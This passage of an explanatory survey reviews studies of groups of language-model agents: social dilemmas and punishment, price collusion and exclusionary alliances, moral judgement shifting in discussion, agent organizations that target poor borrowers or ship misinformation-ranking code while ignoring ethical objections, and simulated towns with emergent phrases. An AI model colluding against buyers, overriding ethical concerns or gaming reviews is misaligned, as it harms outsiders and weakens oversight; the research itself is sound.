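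In another version, a donor could give up units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Gemini agents did this in 14.3% of encounters and ended much poorer. GPT-4o agents punished in 1.7% of encounters, with little effect either way. Claude agents ended richer than in the version without punishment, although they punished in only 0.06% of encounters. Five runs of ten generations contain at most 7,200 encounters, so Claude agents punished about four times in all, which can hardly explain the gain. The threat of punishment may have caused it, since the prompt warned agents that others might punish them too, but the gain may also be due to chance, since there were only five runs and they differed widely.

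Punishment can also protect a bad rule. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes a simulation by Horiguchi and colleagues in which agents could punish cheats and also those who failed to punish cheats. When the prompt made the agents very bold and vengeful, almost all of them cheated in two of ten runs, and agents punished those who punished cheating.

### Reasoning models and public goods

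In a public goods game, each player chooses how much to put into a common pot, which the program multiplies and divides equally. If five players share a pot that doubles, a player who puts in one point gets back only 0.4, although the group as a whole gains. Anagnou and Salge report that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) found that, in such a game, reasoning language models, such as OpenAI's o1 series, cooperated far less than some conventional ones, which kept contributing at a high level. The researchers told the agents how the payoffs worked but didn't tell them to maximise their own payoffs.

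This looks like the reverse of GovSim, where more capable models cooperated more. More calculation may explain both results. In GovSim, it would favour cooperation, because overfishing makes the lake collapse, which is bad for the model as well as for the others. In the public goods game, it would favour free riding, because each point a model contributes returns less than a point to it. The o1 models are old by now, and new experiments are needed to test whether current models still follow the second calculation.

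### A mediator between clashing norms

Sometimes the parties disagree about what a good outcome is and have to negotiate a plan they can all accept. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had three agents plan a cultural festival. One represented an East Asian community and wanted a large midday performance. Another represented a South Asian religious community and required complete silence at midday and bare feet in sacred areas. The third represented a modern Western community and insisted on shoes for safety. They negotiated for ten rounds. After each round, a fourth agent summarised their positions and scored their progress from 0 to 10, with 8 counting as agreement.

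When the summariser only summarised, just one of three negotiations rose above 8, and only occasionally, in the last four rounds. The other two stayed near 5. In one of these, the first agent moved its performance from noon to 11:00, but the second continued to call midday silence a "spiritual necessity", and the compromise failed. When the summariser also proposed solutions, such as a special floor that would make bare feet safe, all three negotiations rose within two or three rounds and then stayed mostly between 9 and 10.

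A proposal that everyone can see could plausibly break a deadlock by giving the agents one plan to react to, but the experiment is weaker than it looks from the curves. The agent that proposed the compromises also scored them, and a mediator may well rate its own plan highly. A separate judge that doesn't know which condition it is reading would remove this problem. The sample is also very small. If mediation had no effect and four of the six negotiations were going to succeed anyway, there would be a one in five chance that all three mediated ones were among those four. The agents also didn't have to carry out the plan, so they lost nothing by giving way.

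### Whether opposed agents drift into agreement

Easy agreement can be a fault when an agent is supposed to represent someone. *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (Liss, Desmond and Gil Gallego, 2026) argues that two agents with opposed goals converge on agreement wherever they start, and that the result satisfies neither. The paper attributes this finding to Chuang and colleagues, whose agents drifted towards the scientific consensus when they discussed opinions. Those agents had no opposed goals, so the earlier study doesn't establish the claim.

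The new study's own results don't fit it well either. In about 60,000 simulated visits to a financial website, one agent tried to persuade a visitor, played by another agent, to contact an adviser. Without any added control, visitors with some personas agreed in over 90% of conversations, but the young "digital native" and the sceptical "fee hawk" agreed in about 1%, so the outcome depended heavily on the starting point. When a visitor did agree, the selling agent fully achieved its goal.

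Liss and colleagues propose to correct the drift with software that chooses the seller's approach and steers the conversation. The software raised the share of visitors who agreed to contact an adviser from 46.1% to 78.1%. Some of the increase may come from the software's design, which limited the range of resistance that visitors could report and kept them from reporting a rise once resistance had begun to fall. For visitors playing a bereaved person, the software lowered the rate from 90.1% to 65.6%. These rates measure the seller's success, and a visitor who wanted to be left alone might prefer the version without the software.

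The claim still points to a real risk, since many models lean towards agreement. An experimenter could test it by giving each agent a private score for every possible deal and counting how often the two accept a deal that their scores make worse for both of them than no deal.

### Cooperation at someone else's expense

GovSim and the donation game contain no outsiders, so cooperation benefits everyone in the simulation, but in a market, sellers who cooperate harm the buyers. Huang and colleagues had three agents sell identical goods that cost 10 to produce. In each of ten rounds, every seller posted a price and could send the others a nonbinding message. The seller with the lowest price won the sale, and sellers that tied shared the profit. No prompt mentioned coordinating prices.

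The repeated-game calculation shows why high prices can last. If all three charge 15, each earns a third of the profit of 5. A seller that charges slightly less takes almost the whole 5 once. If the others respond by selling at cost for good, it earns nothing afterwards. Keeping the price up pays if

(5/3)/(1 − δ) ≥ 5, or δ ≥ ⅔

Huang and colleagues counted a run as collusion if prices climbed over the ten rounds or stayed high. This happened in one of five runs with a basic prompt, in none of five when the prompt also advised sellers to value long-term returns, and in three of five when it added a patient, long-term personality. A patient seller acts as if δ were high, so the last result makes sense, but by the same reasoning, the second group should have shown some collusion too. With only five runs per prompt, the differences could easily be due to chance.

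The experiment doesn't show that talking caused the high prices, because it has no condition in which the sellers are silent. Collusion doesn't require talk. As Anagnou and Salge recount, Calvano and colleagues (2020) found that simple learning algorithms that set prices without communicating learned to keep them above the competitive level, and responded to a price cut with a temporary price war. Messages could still speed up collusion, and could make it easier to detect if someone reads them.

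In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, two agents could benefit from an alliance that shut out a third. Agents A, B and C queued for one processor, which was cheap for only 20 hours. Each had a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage, and could afford the second stage only at the cheap rate. In the normal order, all three would complete their first stages in 18 hours, leaving too little cheap time for any of them to finish. But an agent that had just completed a stage could move another to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, A moved C ahead of B, and in one log A described this as "creating an ally". If C returns the favour, the two can finish both stages in exactly 20 hours, while B can't afford to start. The alliance completes two jobs instead of none, so it would count as a success if judged by total output.

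Vallinder and Hughes also ask, at the end of their paper, how to build agents that learn to cooperate when it benefits society but refuse to collude against people. A high cooperation score in a game with no outsiders doesn't show whether the agents would refuse to collude.

### Stakes that the experimenter supplies

Anagnou and Salge object that in experiments of this kind, the researcher decides how the world is structured and what the agents can gain or lose in it. Vallinder and Hughes, for example, told their agents to "maximize the number of units you have after the final round" and let only the richest half survive. On this view, the norms that emerge follow largely from the payoffs. The experiments show that language models can sustain a norm when given a reason to, but they don't show which norms the models would form by themselves.

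Groups with the same payoffs did not always behave alike, which suggests that payoffs don't explain everything. GPT-4o's success in GovSim varied with the story, and in the donation game Claude and GPT-4o populations moved in opposite directions under identical rules. Repeated games have several stable outcomes, so the same payoffs can lead to different results by chance. Chance could explain the split among Claude's five runs, but it is a poor explanation for GPT-4o, whose average resources declined in all five. Something about the models themselves must have affected the results, although it could as easily be a habit of caution or a misreading of the rules as a value.

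The objection is stronger outside the laboratory. Anagnou and Salge give the example of a purchasing agent that has instructions to get a good deal but is also inclined by its training to help the supplier's agent. Neither aim has a point value, so no payoff table can predict what a market of such agents will do. Agents on public websites are in a similar position, and some have helped one another without being asked.

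A few studies have left the payoffs out. Takata and colleagues (2025) placed GPT-4o agents near a bar that could become crowded, without saying that the agents wanted to enter it. Some left voluntarily, which the researchers describe as acting for the collective good. But the main prompt named the El Farol Bar, a well-known problem in economics, so the model may have recognised the problem. Changing the name to "Bar" made no difference, though the model could still have recognised it from its structure.

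Anagnou and Salge propose running the same interaction with and without an explicit payoff, since any behaviour that persists without one must come from the model or the wording of its instructions. Comparing a model before and after assistant training would help locate the source. They also propose removing the agents' means of rewarding and punishing each other to see whether the behaviour stops. The shorter record in the donation game is a partial test of this kind, and cooperation weakened. For agents already in use, researchers could replay stored logs with the relevant messages removed.

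All these tests have to measure what agents do, because an agent may respond to a sanction by apologising and promising to change, then carry on as before. If harsher sanctions produce longer apologies but no change in behaviour, the agent has nothing at stake that the others can affect.

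## Moral judgement and conduct in groups of agents

Agents discussing right and wrong in a group may all repeat "fairness first" because the phrase appears many times in their prompts, and still act as they did before.

### Evidence that a group has formed a value

A value guides choices across situations, even when following it means giving something up. One way to test a group's apparent value is to end the conversation, give each former member a private task and see whether it still applies that value. The result depends on whether the agents keep their notes, since a new copy of an agent without its notes will show no trace of the group.

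Another test is whether agents apply their agreement to a new case. Agents that agreed to be honest about a missed deadline should also report a billing error in their own favour. The third test is whether they still report the error when doing so loses them money or points.

Even a standard that passes all three may not have come from the group. Anagnou and Salge count a rule as a norm only if similar communities could have settled on a different one. They cite a survey of more than 300 Indian villages, where almost everyone within a village divided harvests between landowner and labourer on the same terms, but the terms differed between otherwise similar villages. High-speed trading firms, by contrast, all seek the fastest connection that technology allows, because the market's design permits no other stable outcome. If twenty groups of one model all reach the same moral view, the model's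 training or the task is a more likely source than the groups' conversations.

The experiments described so far meet few of these conditions. Zheng and colleagues' personality questionnaire came close to a new-case test, but the agents still had their notes and had nothing to lose.

### Dilemmas discussed in pairs and threes

Utilitarian judgements favour whatever produces the most good overall, even if it means breaking a rule or harming someone. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested whether discussion makes models more utilitarian, using classic dilemmas from moral psychology. In "personal" dilemmas, someone causes harm directly, for example by pushing one person to their death to save five. In "impersonal" dilemmas, the harm is indirect, as when someone flips a switch that kills one person and saves many.

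A model working alone wrote one private argument and rated the decision from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the model talked for six rounds and tried to reach a consensus. Each copy then wrote a reflection with a final rating, having been told that the others would not see it.

The statistical model estimates how much a group setting raises the odds of a high rating. Leaving out the terms for differences between dilemmas, it is

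ln[P(Y > k)/P(Y ≤ k)] = βG − κ_k

where Y is the rating, k is any point on the scale, κ_k sets the starting odds for that point, and G is 1 for groups and 0 for single models. Being in a group therefore multiplies the odds of a rating above k by e^β. For personal dilemmas β was 0.594, which multiplies the odds by 1.8. If a single model rated an action 5 or higher 30% of the time, a group member would do so 44% of the time. Impersonal dilemmas showed no significant change, and groups of two and three did not differ significantly.

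The effect varied a lot between models. The last column applies each estimate to the same 30% starting point.

| Model | β | Ratings of 5 or higher, if 30% alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.65 | 69% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.23 | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | 49% |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.68 | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 (significant only in threes) | 0.57 | 43% |

Groups of people also become more utilitarian after discussion. Keshmirian and colleagues cite a 2025 study that attributed this shift entirely to greater sensitivity to consequences. They gave the models the same kind of questionnaire and concluded that the causes vary by model and mostly differ from the human one.

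The evidence for the shift is much better than the evidence for its causes. Across all models, the rise was significant in one kind of scenario, where acting both produces the best outcome and respects the moral rule. Keshmirian and colleagues read this as greater sensitivity to consequences, but greater respect for rules or more willingness to act would also produce it. A second questionnaire measures equal concern for everyone and acceptance of direct harm separately. The paper's text reports that groups showed more equal concern, but its table, as labelled, shows less equal concern in five of the six models and more acceptance of harm in five. If the table's signs are reversed, most groups became less accepting of direct harm, which is hard to reconcile with the main result.

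It is also unclear whether discussion caused the shift. In the paper's sample dialogue, an enemy doctor will kill both of a parent's children in experiments unless the parent hands one over. Two agents rate the decision to hand one over, and their successive scores are 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5. Each reply praises the previous one and adds a reason for leniency, much as small tendencies build up in open-ended conversations. The single models wrote only one reply, so their scores could not drift in this way. A fairer comparison would have one model reflect on the dilemma for six rounds.

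The experiment doesn't apply any of the three tests of a value. The transcript was still in the prompt during the "private" reflection, agents rated only the dilemma they had just discussed, and no answer put them at a disadvantage. All six models also moved in the same direction, which suggests a shared tendency rather than a standard that each group worked out.

Other designs address some of these problems. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), one agent judges a dilemma before and after three peers argue about it, so its first answer serves as the baseline. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) takes its cases from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. These cases are closer to the questions users bring to a chatbot, and they come with human verdicts.

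### A consultancy and a software team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, April 2026) examines what groups of agents produce when they have work to do, rather than how they rate dilemmas. The study, by a team mostly at Anthropic, compared single agents with "AI organizations", whose members have different roles, communicate and work towards a common goal. Most of the results come from Claude Opus 4.1.

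Ten of the 12 tasks took place in a simulated consultancy. Each drew on a major enforcement action by a different US federal agency. In one, a bank asks how to raise its lending profits by 25% and mentions that its most profitable customers are often poorer households and minority communities. This case was based on Countrywide Financial, which paid $335 million to settle allegations of discriminatory lending. Agents playing managers, specialists and interns emailed each other in rounds, and one playing a communications director wrote the proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and simulated their deliberations before writing its own proposal.

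In the other two tasks, a project manager divided a programming job among coders, who approved each other's work. One program had to recommend 50 news articles from a collection that included fake ones, to which Shen and colleagues had assigned higher expected view counts. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

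Language models from several companies graded the consultancy's proposals from 1 to 7 on two rubrics. The ethics rubric had eight parts, including dignity, privacy and freedom from discrimination, adapted from the constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude. The business rubric covered focus on the client's problem, originality, practicality, savings, speed and value. For the software tasks, Shen and colleagues ran the finished programs on new data and measured total views and the share of misinformation for the news task, and average cost and the share of missed cases for the sepsis task. They converted every score to a scale from 0 to 1.

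The table shows the organization's average score minus the single agent's.

| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News | +0.087 | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis | +0.163 | −0.154 | −0.007 |

In one run of the bank task, the single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed products that help customers build credit. An organization proposed seeking customers in low-income postcodes and offering them loans that encourage refinancing. It also planned paperwork to defend the scheme to regulators.

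The trade-off is partly built into the scoring. Proposals score higher on the business rubric if they stick to the client's problem "rather than pivoting" to an easier or more ethical one, so an agent that rejects the client's aim loses business points for the same decision that earns it ethics points. The sepsis score has a different flaw: a program that treats everyone gets a perfect ethics score because it misses no cases. Opus 4.5's single agents mostly wrote programs that defaulted to treating everyone, while its organizations tried to select patients. Selecting patients may show less concern for safety or a more serious attempt at the job.

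### Divided tasks and ignored objections

Shen and colleagues propose two causes, based on their reading of the transcripts. The first is the division of work. An agent that forecasts revenue or searches the web sees only its own part of the problem, and if the manager's instructions to that agent leave out an ethical limit, the limit tends to be lost. Agents with broad roles did raise concerns.

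In one news run, the team's documentation gave minimising misinformation as a goal, but a different agent wrote the ranking code, which scored each article as

0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

and put the highest scores first. If confidence is 0.8, an article with a misinformation score of 0.9 gets 0.87, and one with a score of 0.1 gets 0.31. As a result, 88% of the recommended articles were misinformation. The single agent in the comparison multiplied an article's expected engagement by (1 − 0.7 × misinformation risk), which penalises false articles, and ended with 20%. The team's formula looks more like a programming error than a decision to favour views over truth, so at least some of the measured misalignment may be incompetence.

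The second cause is that agents with concerns failed to correct the others. In the consultancy, agents busy with their own tasks ignored emails that raised ethical objections, then dropped the senders from later emails. In the software team, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. One coder had written a balanced ranking method but still approved a colleague's strategy that maximised misinformation.

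Single agents also refused more often, and refusals score very high on ethics. When Shen and colleagues excluded refusals, the consultancy gap fell from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the seven-point scale, so refusals account for about 22% of it.

To check the automated graders, the researchers asked crowdworkers to rate 74 proposals without telling them which system had written each one. The crowdworkers were told to judge what would happen if a company carried out the proposal, so cautious wording earned no credit. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents 0.72 and organizations 0.38, while the automated graders gave them 0.85 and 0.42. The rank correlation between human and automated scores was moderate, at 0.57. Only one person rated each proposal, so the study doesn't measure how much human raters agree with each other.

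The gap depended heavily on the model. With Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but not in the news task. GPT-4.1 showed little gap because its single agents also scored low on ethics, and GPT-5 mini's organizations struggled to send correctly formatted emails. The structure of the organization mattered much less. Across 90 randomly sampled consultancies, the clearest influence on ethics was the share of agents prompted to disregard ethics.

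An earlier workshop version of the paper was titled *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*. The later title replaces "are" with "can be", which fits the results better.

### A retest with newer models

Several of the same researchers returned to the question in November. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) ran both software tasks about 30 times per arrangement with each of five Claude models, using teams of one manager and eight coders.

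The sepsis program had two explicit targets, to catch at least 95% of cases and to cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. A program that stays within the budget can treat at most 14 patients, so it misses at least half the cases. Meeting the 95% target means catching at least 27 of the 28, which costs at least $1,445 per patient, so no program can meet both targets.

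Teams of Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single copy did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Better models don't reliably have smaller gaps, and a good result on one task is little evidence of a good result on another.

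Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to someone else when others are present. A language model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the whole program, whether any had noticed harm to patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored an average of 24.1 points higher than teams. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 3.9 points, which was no longer statistically significant.

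This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because agents that run more tests may also be more careful in other ways. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome. It was instructed not to reason backwards from the outcome, but this information could still have influenced what it counted as noticing harm. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

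The experiments with remedies are better evidence because the researchers changed the teams themselves. Peer review didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only some models. The best remedy combined a safety document from the manager with a safety lead, who was a coder responsible for the whole program and able to change any file. On the sepsis task, these teams scored 31.8 points higher than ordinary teams and also outscored single agents. On the news task, Opus 4.6 teams still scored 8 points below a single agent.

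A new job description and a document can't have changed the model's weights, so the ordinary teams' failure is poor evidence that the model lacked concern for patients. The model could act on that concern, but seldom did when no agent's instructions covered the program as a whole.

Both studies test whether values from training survive in a group when the setting is unfamiliar and a safer product scores worse on the business goal. Neither tests whether a group can form new values. The retest is not independent and covers only Claude models, so the remedies still need testing on other companies' models.

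### When a group counts as one agent

The consultancy seemed to want profit, although no member was instructed to exploit poor borrowers. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a research funder, warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group may lack its members' safety properties and have dangerous capabilities that none of them has. Whether a group can also have its own goal is a separate question.

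*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) defines a collective agent by behaviour alone. A group counts as one if a simpler model, which treats the group as a single agent rationally pursuing a goal, correctly predicts what the group does, including after someone intervenes to change the situation.

Their simplest example is a learning system with two parts. A critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its only aim is accuracy. An actor picks the action with the highest prediction. Suppose action A brings a reward 20% of the time and action B 70%. An accurate critic predicts 0.2 and 0.7, so the actor picks B. If an experimenter raises A's rate to 90%, the critic updates its prediction and the actor switches to A. Neither part aims at the reward itself, yet we can predict both choices by treating the system as one agent that maximises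 reward.

Under this definition, anything can count as an agent with a trivial goal. A stone, for example, behaves exactly like an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes when its circumstances do. They also prove that, under certain conditions, parts that never adjust to their surroundings can't form a non-trivial agent.

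Collective agency can also come in degrees. In a simulation with five countries and 1,000 citizens, each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizen i gains from the country's own pollution q but suffers from the world total Q:

U_i = a_i q − b_i q² − d_i Q²

Suppose a voting rule picks the q that maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities. Adding them up gives

U = Aq − Bq² − DQ²

where A, B and D are the sums of the citizens' a, b and d. This has the same form as one citizen's utility, so the country behaves exactly like one large citizen. Jørgensen and colleagues then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict each country's new pollution level by treating it as a single agent. Compared with assuming that nothing would change, this reduced the error by 95% under the summing rule and by 89% when the median vote decided. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country,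 the error rose by 9%. Some of that failure comes from the lottery itself, which makes the outcome hard to predict whatever goals the citizens have.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying the framework to groups of language models but haven't yet done so. The news team would be a good first case. An experimenter could change the data so that accurate articles attract the most views. The team would then recommend more accurate articles if it pursues views, but would keep recommending misinformation if it had only made the programming error. In the second case, describing the team as an agent that wants views would lead to the wrong prediction.

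### Training on simulated conversations

If developers train a model on a group's conversations, the model can retain the group's standard even without the records. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Socially Aligned Language Models on Simulated Social Interactions*, argue that people form value judgements by interacting, while language models learn to recite text in isolation and so handle unfamiliar cases and attacks badly. They built a simulated society in which agents get peer feedback on their answers, and used the records as training data.

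The training has three stages: imitation, self-criticism and realignment. According to the 2023 preprint, the resulting model did better than existing methods on six alignment benchmarks. Liu and colleagues also tested it against prompts designed to break its safeguards. Benchmarks with new questions test how the model handles new cases, and anything stored in its weights persists without the group. Neither the benchmarks nor the adversarial prompts require the model to give something up to keep to its standard.

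It is also unclear how much the society contributed. *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (2024) points out that the method relies on a GPT model to rate responses. The trained model may therefore have learned the rater's values, while the simulated society mainly produced varied examples. This second paper proposes a method called MATRIX, in which a model plays every role in a scene that a user's question might lead to, notes the social consequences and revises its answer. Developers then train the model on the results. Pang and colleagues report in the paper's summary that a model with 13 billion weights beat GPT-4 at matching human values, according to 875 user ratings. MATRIX involves no separate agents, so if it works, a model can benefit from imagining a society without taking part in one.

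A newer method trains models to negotiate with each other. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3 14B opposing personas, such as a cost-cutter and a perfectionist, and had them negotiate over 1,100 invented dilemmas. GPT-4o mini judged whether they reached a concrete agreement within seven turns. It then scored a summary of the agreement from 0 to 5 for "collective agency", which the paper defines as an ideal combining knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. Negotiations that ended without agreement scored 0.

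The program ran eight negotiations on each dilemma and converted each reward r into an advantage:

advantage = (r − average reward)/(standard deviation of the rewards)

Training makes the words in a negotiation more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If six negotiations earn 4 points each and two fail and earn 0, the average is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.73. Each successful negotiation then has an advantage of +0.58, and each failed one has an advantage of −1.73.

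Anantaprayoon and colleagues report that the trained model became much better at resolving conflicts and kept its general abilities. It met their ideal about as well as a model trained without negotiation. The conflict test used 100 new dilemmas and new pairs of personas, so the improvement carried over to new but similar cases.

The reward can also teach agents to accept harmful plans. Suppose seven negotiations fail because one agent won't accept a harmful plan, and the eighth ends in a poor compromise worth 1 point. The compromise then gets an advantage of about +2.6, and training discourages the refusals. In Shen and colleagues' consultancy, refusing was often the more ethical response. A developer could avoid discouraging justified refusals by giving them their own score, but the judge would then have to identify which refusals are justified.

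In all three methods, a score, a rater or the model's own judgement of consequences determines which behaviour training reinforces, so the results don't show that talking created a value. A more direct test would start with groups of copies of one model that settle on different standards, such as strict equality in some groups and reward for effort in others. Researchers would train a separate copy on each group's transcripts without a rater, then ask these new copies to divide something new when following the standard would leave them with less. If each new copy followed its own group's standard, the conversations would be the most likely source.

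## Long-running simulated towns

A simulated town has no set end point, unlike a debate between agents, which ends after a few rounds, or the work of a coding team, which ends when the program is finished. The town's agents run side by side for days or weeks, choose most of their own activities and keep records from one day to the next, so words and habits have time to spread.

### How a town works

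In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park and colleagues put 25 language-model agents in a village called Smallville. In *Emergence World* (2026), Akkil, Kokku and colleagues credit that study with pioneering this kind of simulation. The Smallville software kept a record of what each agent observed and scored each entry's importance. From time to time the model reflected, meaning it reread some entries and wrote broader conclusions from them. The conclusions went back into the record, so later reflections could build on them. The model also wrote each agent a daily plan, which it could revise as things happened.

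Emergence World, built by the New York company Emergence, is larger and harsher. It has more than 40 places, including a town hall, a library and a police station, and it follows New York's time and weather. Agents can read real news. They act through more than 120 tools, which are commands that the software carries out, and many of these work only in certain places. For example, agents can vote only at the town hall, and the software checks their location, so they can't just write that they are there.

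Each agent's instructions give it a role, such as scientist, engineer or conflict mediator, but the role doesn't limit what the agent can do. For planning, it has a to-do list, a calendar and routines. The software stores three kinds of memory:

- a dated log of events, actions and conversations, which the agent can search
- a diary, in which the agent periodically sums up what has happened
- a label and a history for each other agent, such as "collaborator" or "rival"

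One agent's remark on Monday can therefore affect what another writes on Friday, if the second agent recorded it in its diary or finds it in the log.

Agents need energy and die if they run out. Any agent at the town hall can propose a change, which passes with 70% of the vote. The agents can add rules to the constitution, share out resources, punish or delete an agent, or create a new one. They can also write the code for a new tool and put it to a vote.

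### Five towns with the same rules

Akkil and colleagues ran five towns of ten agents each for 15 days. The towns differed only in the models used. All had the same roles, resources and rules, and the rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding.

| Town | Survivors | Punches, thefts and arson | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | none | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
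| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | rose steadily to the end | moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favour |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within four days) | rose fast until the town died out | few proposals, mostly approved |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | very few | proposals, but no votes |
| All four models | 3 | rose fast, then levelled off | most votes of any town, about 55% in favour |

The Claude town looks like the most successful of the group because it had no crime, but its politics are less impressive. Of the 332 votes cast in 15 days, 98% were in favour and only about seven were against. Akkil and colleagues regard approval above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping. Models also lean towards agreement in many other experiments, so these votes are little evidence of whether the agents weighed the proposals. The absence of crime isn't evidence that the group formed a norm either, because stealing was already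 banned in the constitution, in every agent's instructions and in the description of the tool for stealing.

The GPT-5-mini town failed in a different way. Agents die only from lack of energy or by a vote, and the agents in this town never voted, so all ten must have run out of energy. That may reflect trouble using the tools more than anything like a value. GPT-5 mini also struggled to send correctly formatted emails in Shen and colleagues' simulated consultancy.

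In the mixed town, the agents voted to create a new member called Lux. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors still spent several days preparing. They passed a welcome protocol and an act to restore the town's founding history, and two of them published a letter telling the newcomer that its arrival "changes everything". Akkil and colleagues describe something similar on a larger scale in the Gemini town, where agents kept up elaborate stories that had no basis in the simulation's state. They call this shared hallucination. An observer can verify this echo effect because the software has a complete record of what is true in the town.

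### How a warning became a stock phrase

Emergence published a second study in September 2026. *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) reports that Emergence ran eight towns of ten agents each for 16 days. Seven towns each used a single model: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Mistral Medium 3.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Grok 4.3 or Qwen 3.7 Max. The eighth mixed several models.

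The best-known phrase from these towns is "the ledger remembers". SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) traces it to an agent running on a Mistral model, which used it to warn its colleagues after finishing a piece of work. The phrase meant that the town keeps a record of what agents do, that others will consult it, and that a reputation builds up over time. A second agent picked it up and passed it on, others followed, and soon the agents were using it without explanation. Fernández de Lis reports nearly 5,000 uses and SmarterArticles more than 5,000. They may have counted slightly different wordings, since Fernández de Lis quotes the phrase as "ledger remembers who".

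Phrases spread easily in simulated towns because each repetition leaves another copy in an agent's log or diary, and a later search can bring it back into a prompt. The metaphor also had an obvious source, because the agents hold and trade credits.

If all the uses came from one town, each agent wrote the phrase an average of about 31 times a day (5,000 ÷ 160). A single agent repeating it about 312 times a day would produce the same total, though Fernández de Lis reports that the other agents adopted it. Counting how many different agents used the phrase each day would be a better measure, and would also show whether it spread gradually or took over suddenly, as words do in the naming game.

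Other terms were more like working vocabulary. In the GPT town, "clean null" came to mean that someone had checked for a signal and found none, so the absence itself was evidence (863 uses). Claude agents used "name-first" for signing a claim and so agreeing to answer for it (1,065 uses). In the mixed town, a "cold read" was an independent check that settled a dispute (1,472 uses).

Baronchelli reports that some expressions became patterns for new ones, and that agents in one town called independent reviewers "cold hands". This usage helps explain an Anthropic agent's remark, quoted by Downes (2026) in *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow*: "A paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time." The remark probably describes a paper that went through three independent reviews and improved after each.

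### Most new names disappear

Famous phrases are a misleading sample because phrases that fail to spread rarely get written about. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (Price, Baronchelli and colleagues, 2026) tracked both successful and failed new names through 2,557,395 messages by 44,845 agents or accounts. The messages came from a public social network, 40 grid worlds and eight simulated towns. Agents coined plenty of names in all three settings, but only a few of these caught on.

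Adoption rose with exposure to a name and was highest near the agent that had coined it. A rough calculation shows why most names would die out. Suppose each agent that uses a name exposes nine others to it, and each of them adopts it with probability q. One user then produces 9q new users on average. If q is 10%, that is 0.9, and the name usually fades. If q is 20%, it is 1.8, and the name has a good chance of reaching the whole town. Small differences in how appealing or useful a name is could therefore determine which few names spread.

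Length may be one of those differences. In the towns and on the social network, agents adopted shorter names more often. Brevity may not be the cause, since agents may give short names to things they expect to mention a lot, and those names would spread anyway. The effect of exposure is also hard to isolate, because agents close to the coiner see the name more but are also more likely to be working on whatever it refers to. An experimenter could separate these causes by giving the same object a short name in some groups and a long one in others, and by controlling which agents see each name.

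How quickly a name spread also seems to depend on what it referred to. The names that spread through a whole town within hours were mostly for tools and proposals, which agents have to mention to use them or vote on them. There was also a burst of naming after agents in one town tried to write to the world outside their simulation. Both findings suggest that agents coin and adopt names when they have shared business to discuss, although the burst comes from a single episode.

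The follow-up experiments are the best evidence that agents don't simply retrieve these names from their training. Price and colleagues found that agents introduce labels even for objects with no distinguishing features, where any label is arbitrary. Independent populations then settled on different conventions, whereas training alone should have led them to much the same labels. The naming conventions therefore meet Anagnou and Salge's criterion for norms, that similar communities could have settled on something else. Most of the group behaviour in the towns has never been tested this way.

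### Codes that develop under pressure

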